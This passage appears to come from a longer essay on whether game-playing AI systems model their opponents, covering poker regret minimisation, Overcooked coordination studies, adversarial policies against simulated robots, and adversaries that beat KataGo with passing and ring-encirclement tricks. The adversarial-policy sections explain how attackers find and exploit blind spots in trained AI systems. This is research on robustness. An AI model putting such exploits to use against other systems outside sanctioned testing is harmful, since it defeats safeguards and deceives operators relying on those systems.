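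Leela can clearly represent the coming moves and still not play them. Sandmann and colleagues found 8,648 puzzles that the network solved in its middle layers and then got wrong in its output. The signs of look-ahead were all present in these puzzles, but 87 percent of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the last layers shifted the network toward safer moves. When the researchers pushed the activations away from safety, the network solved 71.7 percent of the puzzles.

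### How poker programs learned to bluff

Unlike chess players, who can see the whole board, poker players have to guess at each other's cards. Good human players watch for signs of confidence or fear, and bluffing seems to require some idea of what the other person will believe. In 2017, however, the program Libratus beat top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, bluffing frequently. Its successor, Pluribus, beat professionals at the six-player game in 2019. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University developed both programs, and each stored its basic strategy as a very large table, although *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising AI behaviors, describes Libratus as based on a neural network.

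The programs filled in these tables by minimizing regret. After each round against a copy of itself, a program works out how much better it would have done with each of the actions it could have taken. The regret for action a after T rounds is

$$R_T(a) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ u(a, o_t) - u(\sigma_t, o_t) \right]$$

where σ_t is the mix of actions the program used in round t, o_t is the opponent's strategy in that round, and u is the expected payoff. In the simplest version, the program ignores actions with negative regret and chooses among the others in proportion to their regret. If bluffing has a regret of 30 and giving up has a regret of 10, it will bluff three quarters of the time in the next round.

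A poker hand involves a series of decisions, so the programs used an extension called counterfactual regret minimization. It keeps a separate set of regrets for every situation a player can be in, and weights those regrets by how likely the cards and the opponent's play were to lead there. The full game has too many situations to handle this way, so the programs first solved a simplified version and then computed a more detailed strategy for the current situation during play.

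With enough rounds of this procedure, each player's average regret approaches zero. In two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, this brings the players' average strategies close to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. If each player's average regret is at most ε, their average strategies are within 2ε of an equilibrium.

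A very small poker game shows how this leads to bluffing. There is 1 dollar in the pot. The bettor has either a winning or a losing hand, with equal probability, and knows which. The bettor can bet 1 dollar or decline to bet, in which case the players show their cards and the better hand takes the pot. The caller doesn't know who is ahead and can call a bet or fold.

If the bettor never bets, he wins the pot half the time, for an expected value of 0.5. Now suppose he bets every winning hand and half the losing ones, and the caller calls half the time. A winning hand earns 2 dollars if the caller calls and 1 if she folds, or 1.5 on average. A bluff loses 1 dollar if she calls and wins 1 if she folds, which averages to zero. A losing hand that he doesn't bet also earns zero. The bettor's expected value is therefore

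$$0.5 \times 1.5 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.75.$$

The caller can't do better either. Two thirds of the bets she faces come from winning hands and one third are bluffs. Calling loses 1 dollar against a winning hand and wins 2 against a bluff, so it averages zero, the same as folding.

The table shows what the bettor earns with other combinations, assuming he always bets his winning hands.

| Share of losing hands bluffed | Caller always folds | Caller calls half the time | Caller always calls |
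|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Half | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| All | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Two programs given only the rules will find the middle row and column by minimizing regret, without needing to model each other's beliefs. Suppose the bettor never bluffs at first and the caller always folds. Each time the bettor gives up with a losing hand, its regret for not bluffing grows by 1 dollar, so it starts to bluff. Once it bluffs with more than half its losing hands, the caller's regret for folding starts to grow, and the caller calls more often. That makes bluffing unprofitable, so the bettor bluffs less. The frequencies keep swinging, but their averages settle at one half each.

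The same arithmetic helps to explain Libratus's most famous habit. If the bet is s dollars instead of 1, the bettor should bluff with s/(1+s) of his losing hands, the caller should call 1/(1+s) of the time, and the bettor's expected value is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{s}{1+s}\right).$$

This is 0.75 for a bet of 1 dollar and about 0.95 for a bet of 10. Larger bets are always better in this game, because the bettor knows for certain who is ahead. Real players rarely know this, so a huge bet suits only some situations. Human professionals mostly avoided such bets, which they associated with bad players. According to Brown, whose account Dharna and colleagues reproduce, they usually bet between 25 and 100 dollars into a pot of 100, while Libratus sometimes bet around 10,000. These bets unsettled its opponents, who would sit for five minutes with an excellent hand, wondering whether to call,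 although Libratus had learned nothing about what unsettles people.

### Whether this counts as modeling the opponent

Dharna and colleagues say that learning poker "required (implicitly) modeling other players". This is defensible. Bluffing half the time is right only because a caller who wants money would exploit any other frequency, so that frequency contains some information about callers. Each program's regrets also depended on how its opponent played during training.

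On the other hand, how often the bettor should bluff depends only on the size of the pot and the bet, not on the opponent. The middle row of the table earns 0.75 from any caller, even one who knows exactly how often the bettor bluffs, so a strategy near equilibrium doesn't depend on secrecy. Consistent with this, Brown also reports that at the end of each day the organizers gave the professionals a record of every hand Libratus had held, which players normally never get to see, and the professionals still lost.

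The middle row also shows the kind of gain Libratus gave up. The bettor could earn 1.00 by always bluffing against a caller who always folds, but he would have to notice that she always folds. Libratus's basic strategy doesn't respond to the individual opponent, so it belongs at the first grade of agent modeling, in which a system treats other players as part of the environment. Dharna and colleagues are right only if treating players this way counts as modeling them.

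Both programs also had features that tracked real opponents more closely. Libratus recorded which bet sizes the professionals used and computed better responses to them overnight. Pluribus estimated which cards each player might hold by assuming that everyone bet the way it would. Both features are agent models, and Pluribus's resembles a type variable. But Brown and Sandholm built them in, so they are not evidence that self-play alone produces such models.

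The equilibrium guarantee doesn't extend to Pluribus's six-player games. With two players, an opponent who departs from equilibrium can gain only at the other player's expense, and a player who sticks to equilibrium can't lose anything that way. With three or more, one player's mistake can transfer money from a second player to a third. Pluribus still came out ahead across 10,000 hands against professionals, but without a proof that it would. Even in two-player games, the guarantee covers only programs that get close to equilibrium, and the strongest Go programs turned out not to.

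### Cooking with a copy of oneself

A program with no information about people can therefore beat them at poker, but cooperating with them is harder. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains the difference with two small games. In the competitive game, the program plays as if its opponent were perfect and makes a choice that guarantees it 3 points, but the human makes a mistake and the program gets 7. In the cooperative game, it plays as if its partner were perfect and chooses the option that should earn them both 8 points, but the human makes a mistake and they get 1.

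The researchers tested this in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and serve it, which earns the team 20 points. They repeat this as often as they can before time runs out. The researchers used five kitchens. Some were so cramped that the cooks kept bumping into each other, and in one, neither cook could make a soup alone.

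Carroll and colleagues trained one set of programs by self-play and another in a small population of programs that learned by playing with one another. For a third set, they recorded about 16 games played by pairs of people in each kitchen, trained a simple network to imitate those people, and then trained programs to cook with this imitation human. They tested the programs with a second imitation human, made from separate recordings. The self-play programs did very well with copies of themselves but far worse with the second imitation human. The programs trained with the first imitation human did much better with the second than the self-play programs did.

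They then recruited 60 people online and paired each with one type of partner in all five kitchens. The programs trained with an imitation human earned more than those trained by self-play (p = 0.01) or in a population (p < 0.01). They did best in three kitchens and about as well as the better of the other two types in the remaining two. In some cases, one of these programs and a human earned significantly more than two humans playing together.

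The result with real people is less certain than the one in simulation. Carroll and colleagues excluded 41 games. Some were broken, and in many, people mostly watched the program or got in its way. With those games included, the advantage over self-play was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). The researchers also suspect that people compensated for the self-play programs' faults by learning their habits, which the imitation human used in simulation could not do.

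In one kitchen with two pots, the self-play program used only the top one. It would wait for its human partner to deliver soup from that pot while the human was filling the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, its play usually depended on players moving in one particular direction for each part of the job, and it kept colliding with people until they gave way. The self-play programs also did poorly when the researchers used them to predict what people would do next.

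Self-play had adapted these programs to one partner, whose habits became part of the task they learned. This is another example of the first grade, and here it does harm because the program acts as if its human partner were another copy of itself.

A simpler task shows how arbitrary such habits can be. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) had four agents start in the middle of a five-by-five grid and spread out to four different destinations. There are 24 equally good ways to assign the agents to the destinations, and agents trained by self-play need to learn only one. Agents trained this way scored 990 with copies of themselves, but 77 with agents from separate training runs, which had learned other assignments.

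### Better partners without human data

The obvious remedy is to train with human data, as Carroll and colleagues did, but such data is expensive. It also gives the system information about people, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to keep an AI ignorant of them. Most later researchers have instead tried to make the training partners more varied.

In one popular method, fictitious co-play, a program learns to cooperate with many self-play agents saved at different stages of training, so some of its partners are skilled and others are clumsy. But these partners are all trained toward the same goal. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) shows why this is a problem, using an *Overcooked* kitchen with both onions and tomatoes. Onion soup was the efficient choice, so every partner made it. When a human wanted to make tomato soup, the program spoiled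 the plan.

Kang and colleagues vary the behavior of the training partners by penalizing them for entering certain states, which forces them to find other ways to do the task. On the four-destination task, their agents scored 982 with copies of themselves and 957 with agents from separate training runs. This nearly eliminates the gap, but the test partners were still AI agents trained by the same method.

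Another approach is to train a single program to work in any kitchen. Carroll and colleagues, who had trained a separate program for each kitchen, wondered in 2019 whether such a program might need more general habits, closer to those of people. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) tried this approach in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, using software that can generate about 10¹⁷ different kitchens. Their program trained only with copies of itself, but the kitchen kept changing, so a habit such as always using the top pot was of little use.

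Jha and colleagues tested their program with 80 people in two of the original kitchens, which they had left out of its training. It scored higher than the fictitious co-play program (p < 0.001), even though that program had trained in those kitchens. It scored lower than E3T, a method that makes the training partner act partly at random and adds a separate network to predict the partner's actions. But people rated the new program as more adaptable and less frustrating than any of the others, and it bumped into them least. Jha and colleagues think its tendency to adapt may have lowered its score when its human partner was playing badly.

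In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied both the partners and the kitchens. They trained six agents by self-play across many kitchens and saved each at an early, middle and late stage of training. A new program then learned to work with all the saved versions in many kitchens, while also learning to predict the next state of the game. In a study with 73 people and two unfamiliar kitchens, the program scored significantly higher than each of five other methods, including fictitious co-play and Jha and colleagues' program. People also rated it the most adaptable.

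Methods that use no human data have clearly improved a lot since 2019. It's harder to say how much of the original gap remains, because the 2026 study had no pairs of humans for comparison and no program trained on human data. It also left out E3T, which had scored highest in the 2025 study. The ring-shaped kitchen provides some indirect evidence. People averaged 3.25 there with an expert human partner, and in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), CoMeDi, a program trained to handle a variety of conventions, did slightly better (p = 0.045). Zhang and colleagues' program then beat CoMeDi in their own study, which used that kitchen and one other. The best programs may therefore be about as good as an expert human partner in at least one small kitchen, but the two studies used different participants and procedures.

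Zhang and colleagues also found that they could use linear probes on their program's activations to identify whether it was working with an early, middle or late-stage partner. The probes became more accurate as the game went on. The researchers then applied the same probes to games with people, although no human had taken part in the program's training. The participants classified as late-stage partners reported the most experience with *Overcooked*, but the match was loose.

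The program also behaved differently with different partners. In one situation, it was holding an onion while one pot needed one more onion to start cooking and a closer pot needed two. With a skilled partner it tended to use the closer pot, apparently because the partner was likely to add the last onion. With a poorly trained partner it tended to finish the farther pot itself. This is good behavioral evidence for a type variable, the second grade of agent modeling, but the team didn't patch the activations to check whether the skill estimate changed the program's choice.

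The same kind of probe could not read the partner's stage from the program that had trained only with copies of itself, even though that program had also trained in a huge variety of kitchens. It had never trained with a partner whose skill differed from its own, so an estimate of skill would have been useless to it. This fits the results for Leela and the poker programs, but the two cooking programs also differed in another way. Zhang and colleagues' program had to predict the next state of the game, which depends partly on what the partner does. Testing whether varied partners are enough would require running the probes on a program that trained with such partners but had no prediction task.

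## Simulated robots that win by lying on the ground

In self-play, a program's opponent changes as it learns. To produce an adversarial policy, researchers instead freeze one player, the victim, and train another program, the adversary, to beat the victim using only actions the game allows. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues did this in games between simulated robots.

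Most of the robots have humanlike bodies. In *You Shall Not Pass*, a runner tries to reach a finish line, and a blocker wins if the runner fails. *Kick and Defend* is a soccer penalty shootout. In *Sumo Humans*, a robot wins by staying on its feet until its opponent falls, and *Sumo Ants* is the same game with four-legged robots. Each robot senses the position, speed and contact forces of its own joints, and the positions of its opponent's joints.

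Another team had trained the victims by self-play against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents. This took between 680 million and 1.36 billion timesteps, the moments at which a robot chooses how to move. Gleave and colleagues trained each adversary for only 20 million, less than 3 percent as many. They used ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things out and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to reward. The adversary received a reward only at the end of the game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or draw. It had no access to the victim's network.

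### How the adversary beats the runner

In *You Shall Not Pass*, the adversary lies contorted on the ground and never stands up, and the runner falls over without being touched. The adversary won 86 percent of games against this runner, while the normal blocker from self-play training won 47 percent.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues made a "masked" runner, which used the same network but received a fixed, typical starting position for the blocker instead of its real position. The table shows how often each blocker won.

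| Runner | Normal blocker | Adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the blocker | 47% | 86% |
| Masked | 78% | 1% |

With its view of the opponent masked, the runner did worse against the normal blocker, as expected, but much better against the adversary. It could run past an adversary it couldn't see, so the adversary must win through what the runner sees, not by being good at blocking in general.

Gleave and colleagues tested whether any unfamiliar opponent would make the runner fall. They used two opponents that nobody had trained to beat it, one that moved at random and one that applied no force at its joints. Both won less than 1 percent of games, so the adversary must have found particular positions that the runner handles badly. In *Kick and Defend*, however, the same two opponents won between 30 and 50 percent of games, so unfamiliarity alone may explain much of the adversary's success there.

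The team also recorded the victims' activations, which differed most from those in normal play when the victim faced an adversary. Random opponents made them almost as unusual but hardly ever won at *You Shall Not Pass*, so unusual activations can't be the whole explanation either.

In *Sumo Humans*, a robot that falls loses, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring instead of lying down. In 88 percent of games, one victim fell over trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the adversary won only 62 and 45 percent of games, less than the best normal opponents did. Adversaries did much worse in *Sumo Ants*. Gleave and colleagues suggest that an ant's body gives the adversary fewer joint positions to confuse the victim with (15 numbers instead of 24).

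More training protected the runner only from the adversary it had trained against. After practicing against both that adversary and the normal blocker, the runner lost to the adversary only about 10 percent of the time, though the normal blocker's win rate rose to 57 percent. The researchers then trained a new adversary against the improved runner, and it won at least as often as the first one had. The new adversary also beat the original runner, but it used a more conventional method, lying on the ground and tripping the runner.

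These results also show that self-play had not brought the victims close to a Nash equilibrium. If the runner and the normal blocker had been in equilibrium, no other blocker could have won more than 47 percent of games against that runner. Later adversaries exploited the same kind of weakness in superhuman Go programs.

### A fixed opponent becomes part of the environment

It is tempting to say that the adversary knows how to confuse the runner. The mathematics of its training doesn't require it to know that there is a runner. As in the earlier formula for an opponent who never adapts, Gleave and colleagues fold the victim's fixed policy into the environment, and they do the same with the rewards:

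$$T_\alpha(s, a_\alpha) = T(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu), \qquad R'_\alpha(s, a_\alpha, s') = R_\alpha(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu, s'), \qquad a_\nu \sim \pi_\nu(\cdot \mid s)$$

As before, s is the current state (here including both robots' bodies), s′ is the next state, and T gives the transition probabilities given both players' actions. The adversary's action is a_α and its reward is R_α. The victim draws its action a_ν from its fixed policy π_ν, which depends only on the state. T_α and R′_α are the transitions and rewards the adversary faces when the victim's policy is treated as part of the environment. The adversary therefore has an ordinary one-player problem of maximizing total reward over time.

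An invented example shows what this means. Suppose that when the blocker lies down, the runner steps left 75 percent of the time and right 25 percent. It falls 90 percent of the time after stepping left and 10 percent after stepping right. The chance that lying down makes the runner fall is

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70.$$

The adversary is at the first grade of agent modeling because it treats this 0.70 like the chance of slipping on a patch of ice. If a new runner steps left only 25 percent of the time, the chance drops to 0.30, and an adversary that has learned only the old figure will keep lying down until it relearns.

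The adversary may not represent the 0.70. It doesn't have the victim's policy, so it can't calculate T_α in advance and has to learn by playing. The algorithm Gleave and colleagues used adjusts the probabilities of actions and learns to estimate how much reward will follow from a state. It doesn't require the adversary to predict what the victim will do. An adversary can therefore learn that lying down works better than standing up without learning how often either works.

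The reduction is exact for the runner in *You Shall Not Pass*, whose network has no memory. The victims in the other games have memory, so their actions also depend on what happened earlier. The equation still holds if s includes the victim's memory, but the adversary can't see that memory. An adversary that kept track of it would have an advantage, so there is some reason to model a victim even when its policy is fixed.

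### What adversaries seem to know about their victims

The equation shows that the adversary doesn't need a separate model of the victim, but the adversary may still have one. Gleave and colleagues analyzed only the victims' activations, so their study leaves open whether a probe could predict the runner's next step from the adversary's activations. The adversary receives the positions of the runner's joints and might well use them to anticipate a stumble.

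Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022) provide some indirect evidence in *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*. They observe that ordinary adversaries treat the victim "as any other part of the environment". They trained adversaries against 20 victims in a simulated soccer game and let some of the adversaries see the victim's activations at every timestep. After 5 million timesteps, these adversaries did as well as ordinary ones did after 50 million, and they ended up stronger.

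The victim computes its activations from the same view of the field that the adversary has, so an adversary that had already worked out everything useful about the victim's internal state would have gained nothing from seeing it. The ordinary adversaries had evidently not worked all of this out, even after 50 million timesteps, though they may have learned part of it.

*Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) instead gives the adversary a separate network trained to imitate the victim. The better of its two versions won 90 percent of games in *Kick and Defend* and 87 percent in *Sumo Humans*, compared with 80 and 77 percent for the best earlier methods. In *You Shall Not Pass*, its win rate was one percentage point below that of the best earlier method. So a model of the victim seems to help in some of these games, but an adversary may need to know very little about the runner to make it fall.

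An adversary's trick can also work on victims it has never met. Lim and Soh (2022), in *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained five robots to load two boxes onto a cart while a simulated human wandered about at random on the other side of a road. Neither could cross, so the human could affect the robot only by being visible. The researchers then trained simulated humans to lower the robots' scores. Some learned to loiter near a corner of the map, which made the robot freeze on its way to the second box. One robot's score fell by 6.05 points, on a task worth at most 6, when it faced an adversary trained on a different robot. (Scores can go below zero because each timestep carries a small penalty.)

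This adversary can't have relied entirely on the quirks of the robot it trained against. Lim and Soh suspect the robots were vulnerable because the random walker had rarely visited some parts of the map. When they trained robots with a human who wandered more widely, the adversaries no longer had any obvious effect. If this explanation is right, the adversary had found a gap in the robots' training, and it could do so by learning where to stand, without any information about why that worked.

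### When competence requires a model of the world

A more capable agent might have to model its victim's effects. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent good at a wide enough range of goals must contain a model of its environment, meaning an estimate of the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state. A fixed victim is part of the environment, so the theorem would cover its effects too.

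The proof assumes an environment with finitely many states, each reachable from every other, at least two actions, and fixed transition probabilities. The agent sees the whole state and doesn't act at random. It can be given different goals, each a sequence of subgoals or a choice between sequences, such as "fix the machine step by step, or find an engineer and report it". A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

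Under these assumptions, anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can recover an estimate P̂ of each true transition probability P, with an error of at most

$$\left|\hat P - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

If P is 0.7 and the failure rate is 10 percent, the error is at most 0.22 at depth 11 and 0.07 at depth 101. Agents that can handle longer goals must therefore contain more accurate models.

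The proof relies on giving the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose an agent facing the invented runner can be told to pursue any goal, not just winning. It will lie down in front of the runner ten times and must choose at the start between "the runner falls at most r times" and "the runner falls more than r times". A good agent picks the second goal when r is 0 and the first when r is 10. If the chance of a fall is 0.7, the best point to switch is r = 7. An observer who sees the agent switch there can conclude that the chance is between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 attempts, the range would be only about 0.01 wide. An agent that sometimes fails may switch a little too early or late, which makes the estimate less precise.

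An observer who knows the physics can recover the runner's policy. Falls follow 90 percent of left steps and 10 percent of right steps, so a 0.70 chance of falling means the runner steps left with probability (0.70 − 0.10)/0.80 = 0.75. A sufficiently general agent would thus contain accurate information about how its victim behaves, but the theorem doesn't require the agent to store that information separately from the physics. The agent could therefore have the world model the theorem guarantees and only the lowest grade of agent modeling. It could model the combined system very well and still be wrong about everything involving the runner once someone replaced that runner with another.

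Richens and colleagues also caution that the theorem shows that the agent's policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan. A successful probe has the same limitation. They tested the recovery method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered models still had low average error.

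*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't see the whole state, as long as their failure rate is below one half. This may not cover victims with hidden memories, because the goals in the proof refer to the true state. An agent that can't see that state can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. Cifuentes notes that if goals referred only to what the agent observes, it might not need to know the underlying environment at all. A penalty for taking too long might also break the result, because the proof lets the agent wander at random without a time limit.

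### Why one goal guarantees so little

The theorem doesn't strictly apply to Gleave and colleagues' adversaries, because the robots' joints move continuously and there are infinitely many states. Even in a finite version of the game, the adversaries' single goal would still be a problem, because the recovery method compares how an agent behaves as it switches between goals, and these adversaries only ever try to win.

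Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculate how much a single goal does guarantee. They consider an observer who at first knows nothing about the transition probabilities and then learns which policy is best for some reward. If the environment has n states (n no longer means depth) and m actions, the observer gains exactly

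$$n \log_2 m$$

bits of information. The reason is that an optimal policy picks the right one of m actions in each of n states, and each correct choice is worth log₂ m bits. This holds for any reward that depends on the state and isn't the same everywhere.

In an environment the size of the one Richens and colleagues tested, with 20 states and 5 actions, specifying the best action in each state takes about 46 bits. A complete description of the environment would need 1,900 separate probabilities, each with any value from 0 to 1. The 46 bits contain little information about what the actions do. If lying down works 70 percent of the time and standing up works 40 percent, the best policy is to lie down, and it would still be the best policy if lying down worked only 50 percent of the time.

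The result applies to optimal, deterministic policies without memory. The robots' adversaries weren't optimal, and Harwood and colleagues leave such cases to future work. Still, the result shows why a high win rate is poor evidence of a detailed model. Richens and colleagues prove something similar for agents with many goals, each of which must be achieved in a single step. Even if such an agent is optimal, its policy puts no limits on what the transition probabilities could be.

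When an agent does well on more than one goal but not on all of them, the guarantee covers only parts of its world model. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows how to certify an agent's model of one transition at a time, using goals whose difficulty depends only on that transition. An agent that does well on those goals must have an accurate estimate of the transition's probability, but it can be completely wrong about transitions that don't matter to its success. A blocker tested only on making the runner fall could therefore have a good model of how the runner reacts to a body on the ground, even if its model of what the runner does after crossing the line is useless.

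The demands on an adversary change if it must beat several victims without being told which one it faces. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that must do well in several environments that look the same at some crucial moment but call for different actions. It proves that a nearly optimal agent's memory must differ between the environments at that moment.

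Suppose two runners reach the same position, and one falls only if the blocker lies down while the other falls only if the blocker kneels. Choosing wrongly lowers the blocker's chance of winning by 50 percentage points. If the blocker always reaches this position and comes within 5 points of the best possible win rate against each runner, it can choose wrongly at most 10 percent of the time against either. Someone who could read its memory could then identify the runner at least 90 percent of the time.

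That memory would be a variable for the opponent's type, which is the second grade of agent modeling. The probe results for the two cooking programs fit this pattern. Gleave and colleagues trained each adversary against a single victim, so winning didn't require it to tell one runner from another.

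## An adversary that beats superhuman Go programs and loses to amateurs

Poor training can't explain the defeat of a top Go program, though it might explain the falls of the simulated robots, which were clumsy by human standards. Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones and try to control more of the board. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained adversaries against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

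Like the chess program Leela, KataGo learned by self-play and combines a neural network with search. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before it moves. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search and, with more than 128 visits, better than any human.

### The passing trick

A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and the game ends when both players pass in a row. The first adversary takes one corner of the board and leaves a few stray stones in the much larger area that KataGo controls. Human players would agree that the strays are dead and remove them before counting. Under the computer rules used here, the strays stay on the board, and an area containing enemy stones earns no points. KataGo needs to capture the strays before passing, but it passes without doing so. The adversary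 then passes too and wins on the count.

KataGo had trained on these rules, and the researchers had set it to play by them, so its losses were more than a technicality, even though a human might pass in the same position. Playing without search, it passed and lost in 247 of 250 games. On average, when it was one move from losing by 86 points, it predicted that it would win by about 135.

Just before KataGo passed, the adversary's network estimated the adversary's chance of winning at 98.6 percent, close to the true rate of 98.8 percent. That estimate is accurate only against an opponent that passes too early. When the researchers prevented KataGo from passing until it was safe, the adversary lost every game. The adversary's network had therefore learned something about KataGo, at least at the first grade of agent modeling, in which a network learns the other player's habits as part of how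 the game works.

### The encircled group

The researchers then trained a second adversary against the version of KataGo that could no longer pass too early. This adversary exploits the rule for capturing stones. A player captures a connected group by filling the last of its liberties, which are the empty points next to it.

The adversary starts by building a small group that looks doomed. KataGo surrounds it with stones that link up into a ring. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from the outside and captures it, which is usually enough to win. In one typical game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90 percent before move 10, and the adversary began its encirclement around move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find.

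This adversary won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, it still won 72 percent of 50 games. Its training took about 14 percent as much computing as KataGo's. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) put the share nearer 10 percent, because their estimate of the computing used to train KataGo is higher.

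The same adversary plays Go badly. A novice on the research team beat it, and after more than 2,300 games against the public on the Go server KGS, it ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

For most of the game, KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99 percent. Often the estimate collapses only one move before the capture, too late to save the ring. In a sample of 25 lost games at 10 million visits, the last chance to save it came about eight moves before the capture on average.

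David Wu, who created KataGo, has suggested that the attack works because the network miscounts the liberties of ring-shaped groups. The network seems to count liberties by passing information from each stone to its neighbors. This works in a group shaped like a line or a branching tree, but in a ring the information can travel all the way around and be counted again, so the network might count six or nine liberties when there are only three. A comment under *Go has been un-solved*, a forum post about the attack, estimates that this kind of counting gives the right answer in more than 99.9 percent of cases, so training puts little pressure on the network to replace it.

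Wang and colleagues found some support for this. When they changed a stone or two to break a ring, without affecting who was winning or which groups were safe, the estimates of many KataGo networks changed dramatically. More search helps only up to a point, because the adversary learned to set traps that take longer to close. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost, it still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

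### An opponent model that the researchers supplied

The researchers let the adversary predict KataGo's replies during its search by running KataGo's own network on the position. The adversary had no access to the numbers inside that network, but it could get the network's move in any position. The adversary therefore doesn't prove that a program trained only to win will learn to predict its opponent.

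An ordinary search values a move by assuming that the opponent will find the best reply. The adversary's search instead averages over the replies that the victim is likely to make:

$$V(a) = \sum_b \pi_\nu(b \mid a)\,\max_c v(a,b,c)$$

Here a is the adversary's move, b is the victim's reply, c is the adversary's next move, v is the adversary's chance of winning from there, and π_ν is the victim's policy. (The real search looks further ahead, but it treats the victim's moves in the same way.)

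Suppose the adversary can set a trap that gives it a 99 percent chance of winning if the victim ignores it and 1 percent if the victim defends. A safer move gives it 5 percent either way. An ordinary search values the trap at 1 percent and plays the safer move. If the victim's network would ignore the trap 90 percent of the time, the trap is worth

$$0.9 \times 0.99 + 0.1 \times 0.01 \approx 0.89$$

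and the adversary sets it. Bad moves against a good player can be excellent moves against KataGo, and the search can tell which ones because it can look up what KataGo would do.

This is a model of the third grade, which predicts another agent's acts, but it isn't implicit. The robots' adversaries had no such help and had to find out by trial and error what worked.

### How much an accurate model helped

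The standard search predicts KataGo's moves using its network but not its search, so the predictions are exact only when KataGo plays without searching. Wang and colleagues also built a version that ran KataGo's full search for every prediction. This version needs far more compute, because the amount it uses grows in proportion to KataGo's search.

Against KataGo at 8 visits, the passing adversary won 15 percent of its games with the standard predictions and 88 percent with the exact ones. At 16 visits, it won only 8 percent even with exact predictions, since knowing what an opponent will do doesn't help much when the opponent is going to make the right move.

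In the ring attack, whether exact predictions helped depended on how well the adversary was trained. An earlier version won all its test games with exact predictions and won fewer with approximate ones. The final version did so well with the standard predictions that exact ones added nothing, at least up to 128 victim visits, the most the researchers could practically test this way.

Better predictions could still have prevented some of its losses. The adversary lost nine of 50 games against KataGo at a million visits. In five of those, it had trapped the ring and then let it escape. The researchers returned to these five positions and included some search by KataGo in the adversary's predictions. The adversary found the winning move in two positions with 10 visits of simulated search, in three with 100, and in all five with 100,000. So an adversary can do better by roughly modeling a victim's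 search than by exactly modeling the victim without search.

They also proposed training a separate network to predict the victim's moves from its games with the adversary. Such a network would have been closer to a model the adversary formed from experience, but they didn't test it.

### What the adversary's own network learned

The adversary's network may have absorbed some of this information during training, because training pushed its choice of moves toward the results of the search. Tseng and colleagues partly tested this by switching off the search in three later adversaries, so that they could no longer consult the victim's network during play. The adversaries still won 13 to 29 percent of their games against superhuman victims using 512 visits. With a search of 600 visits, the adversaries won 81 to 91 percent.

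A novice would normally have no chance against these victims, so the networks must have learned a lot about what works against them. That doesn't mean they learned to predict the victims' moves, because a network could learn to build a ring and surround it the way the robot adversary learned to lie down.

KataGo is also trained to predict the opponent's next move, a side task that speeds up learning. Wang and colleagues built their adversary on KataGo's design and credit its side tasks with helping the adversary learn from early games that it lost. The adversary's network was therefore probably trained to predict the victim's next move, so finding that move in its activations with a probe would be weak evidence that it had learned to model the victim just from training to win.

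What the adversary learned was fairly specific to the network it trained against. When Wang and colleagues retrained the ring adversary against a newer KataGo network, its win rate against the old network fell from 97 to 56 percent. A player that understood the general weakness would have been less likely to get worse at exploiting it in the old network.

### Trying the attack on other programs

Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo are two other superhuman Go programs that learned by self-play. Without further training, the ring adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1 percent) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5 percent). These rates are far below its 97 percent against KataGo, but they are remarkable for a player at a beginner's level and show that other programs share the weakness.

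The adversary was at a disadvantage in these games because its search still predicted KataGo's moves, although it was playing a different program. It had the same disadvantage when it lost to people. Wang and colleagues suspect that accurate predictions of human opponents wouldn't have helped it win much more, since its attacks often failed even against other versions of KataGo. One could test whether accurate predictions would help against Leela Zero by letting the adversary's search use Leela Zero's network, without retraining the adversary's own. If it then won most of its games, that would suggest its own network had learned something general and the wrong predictions had kept it from winning more.

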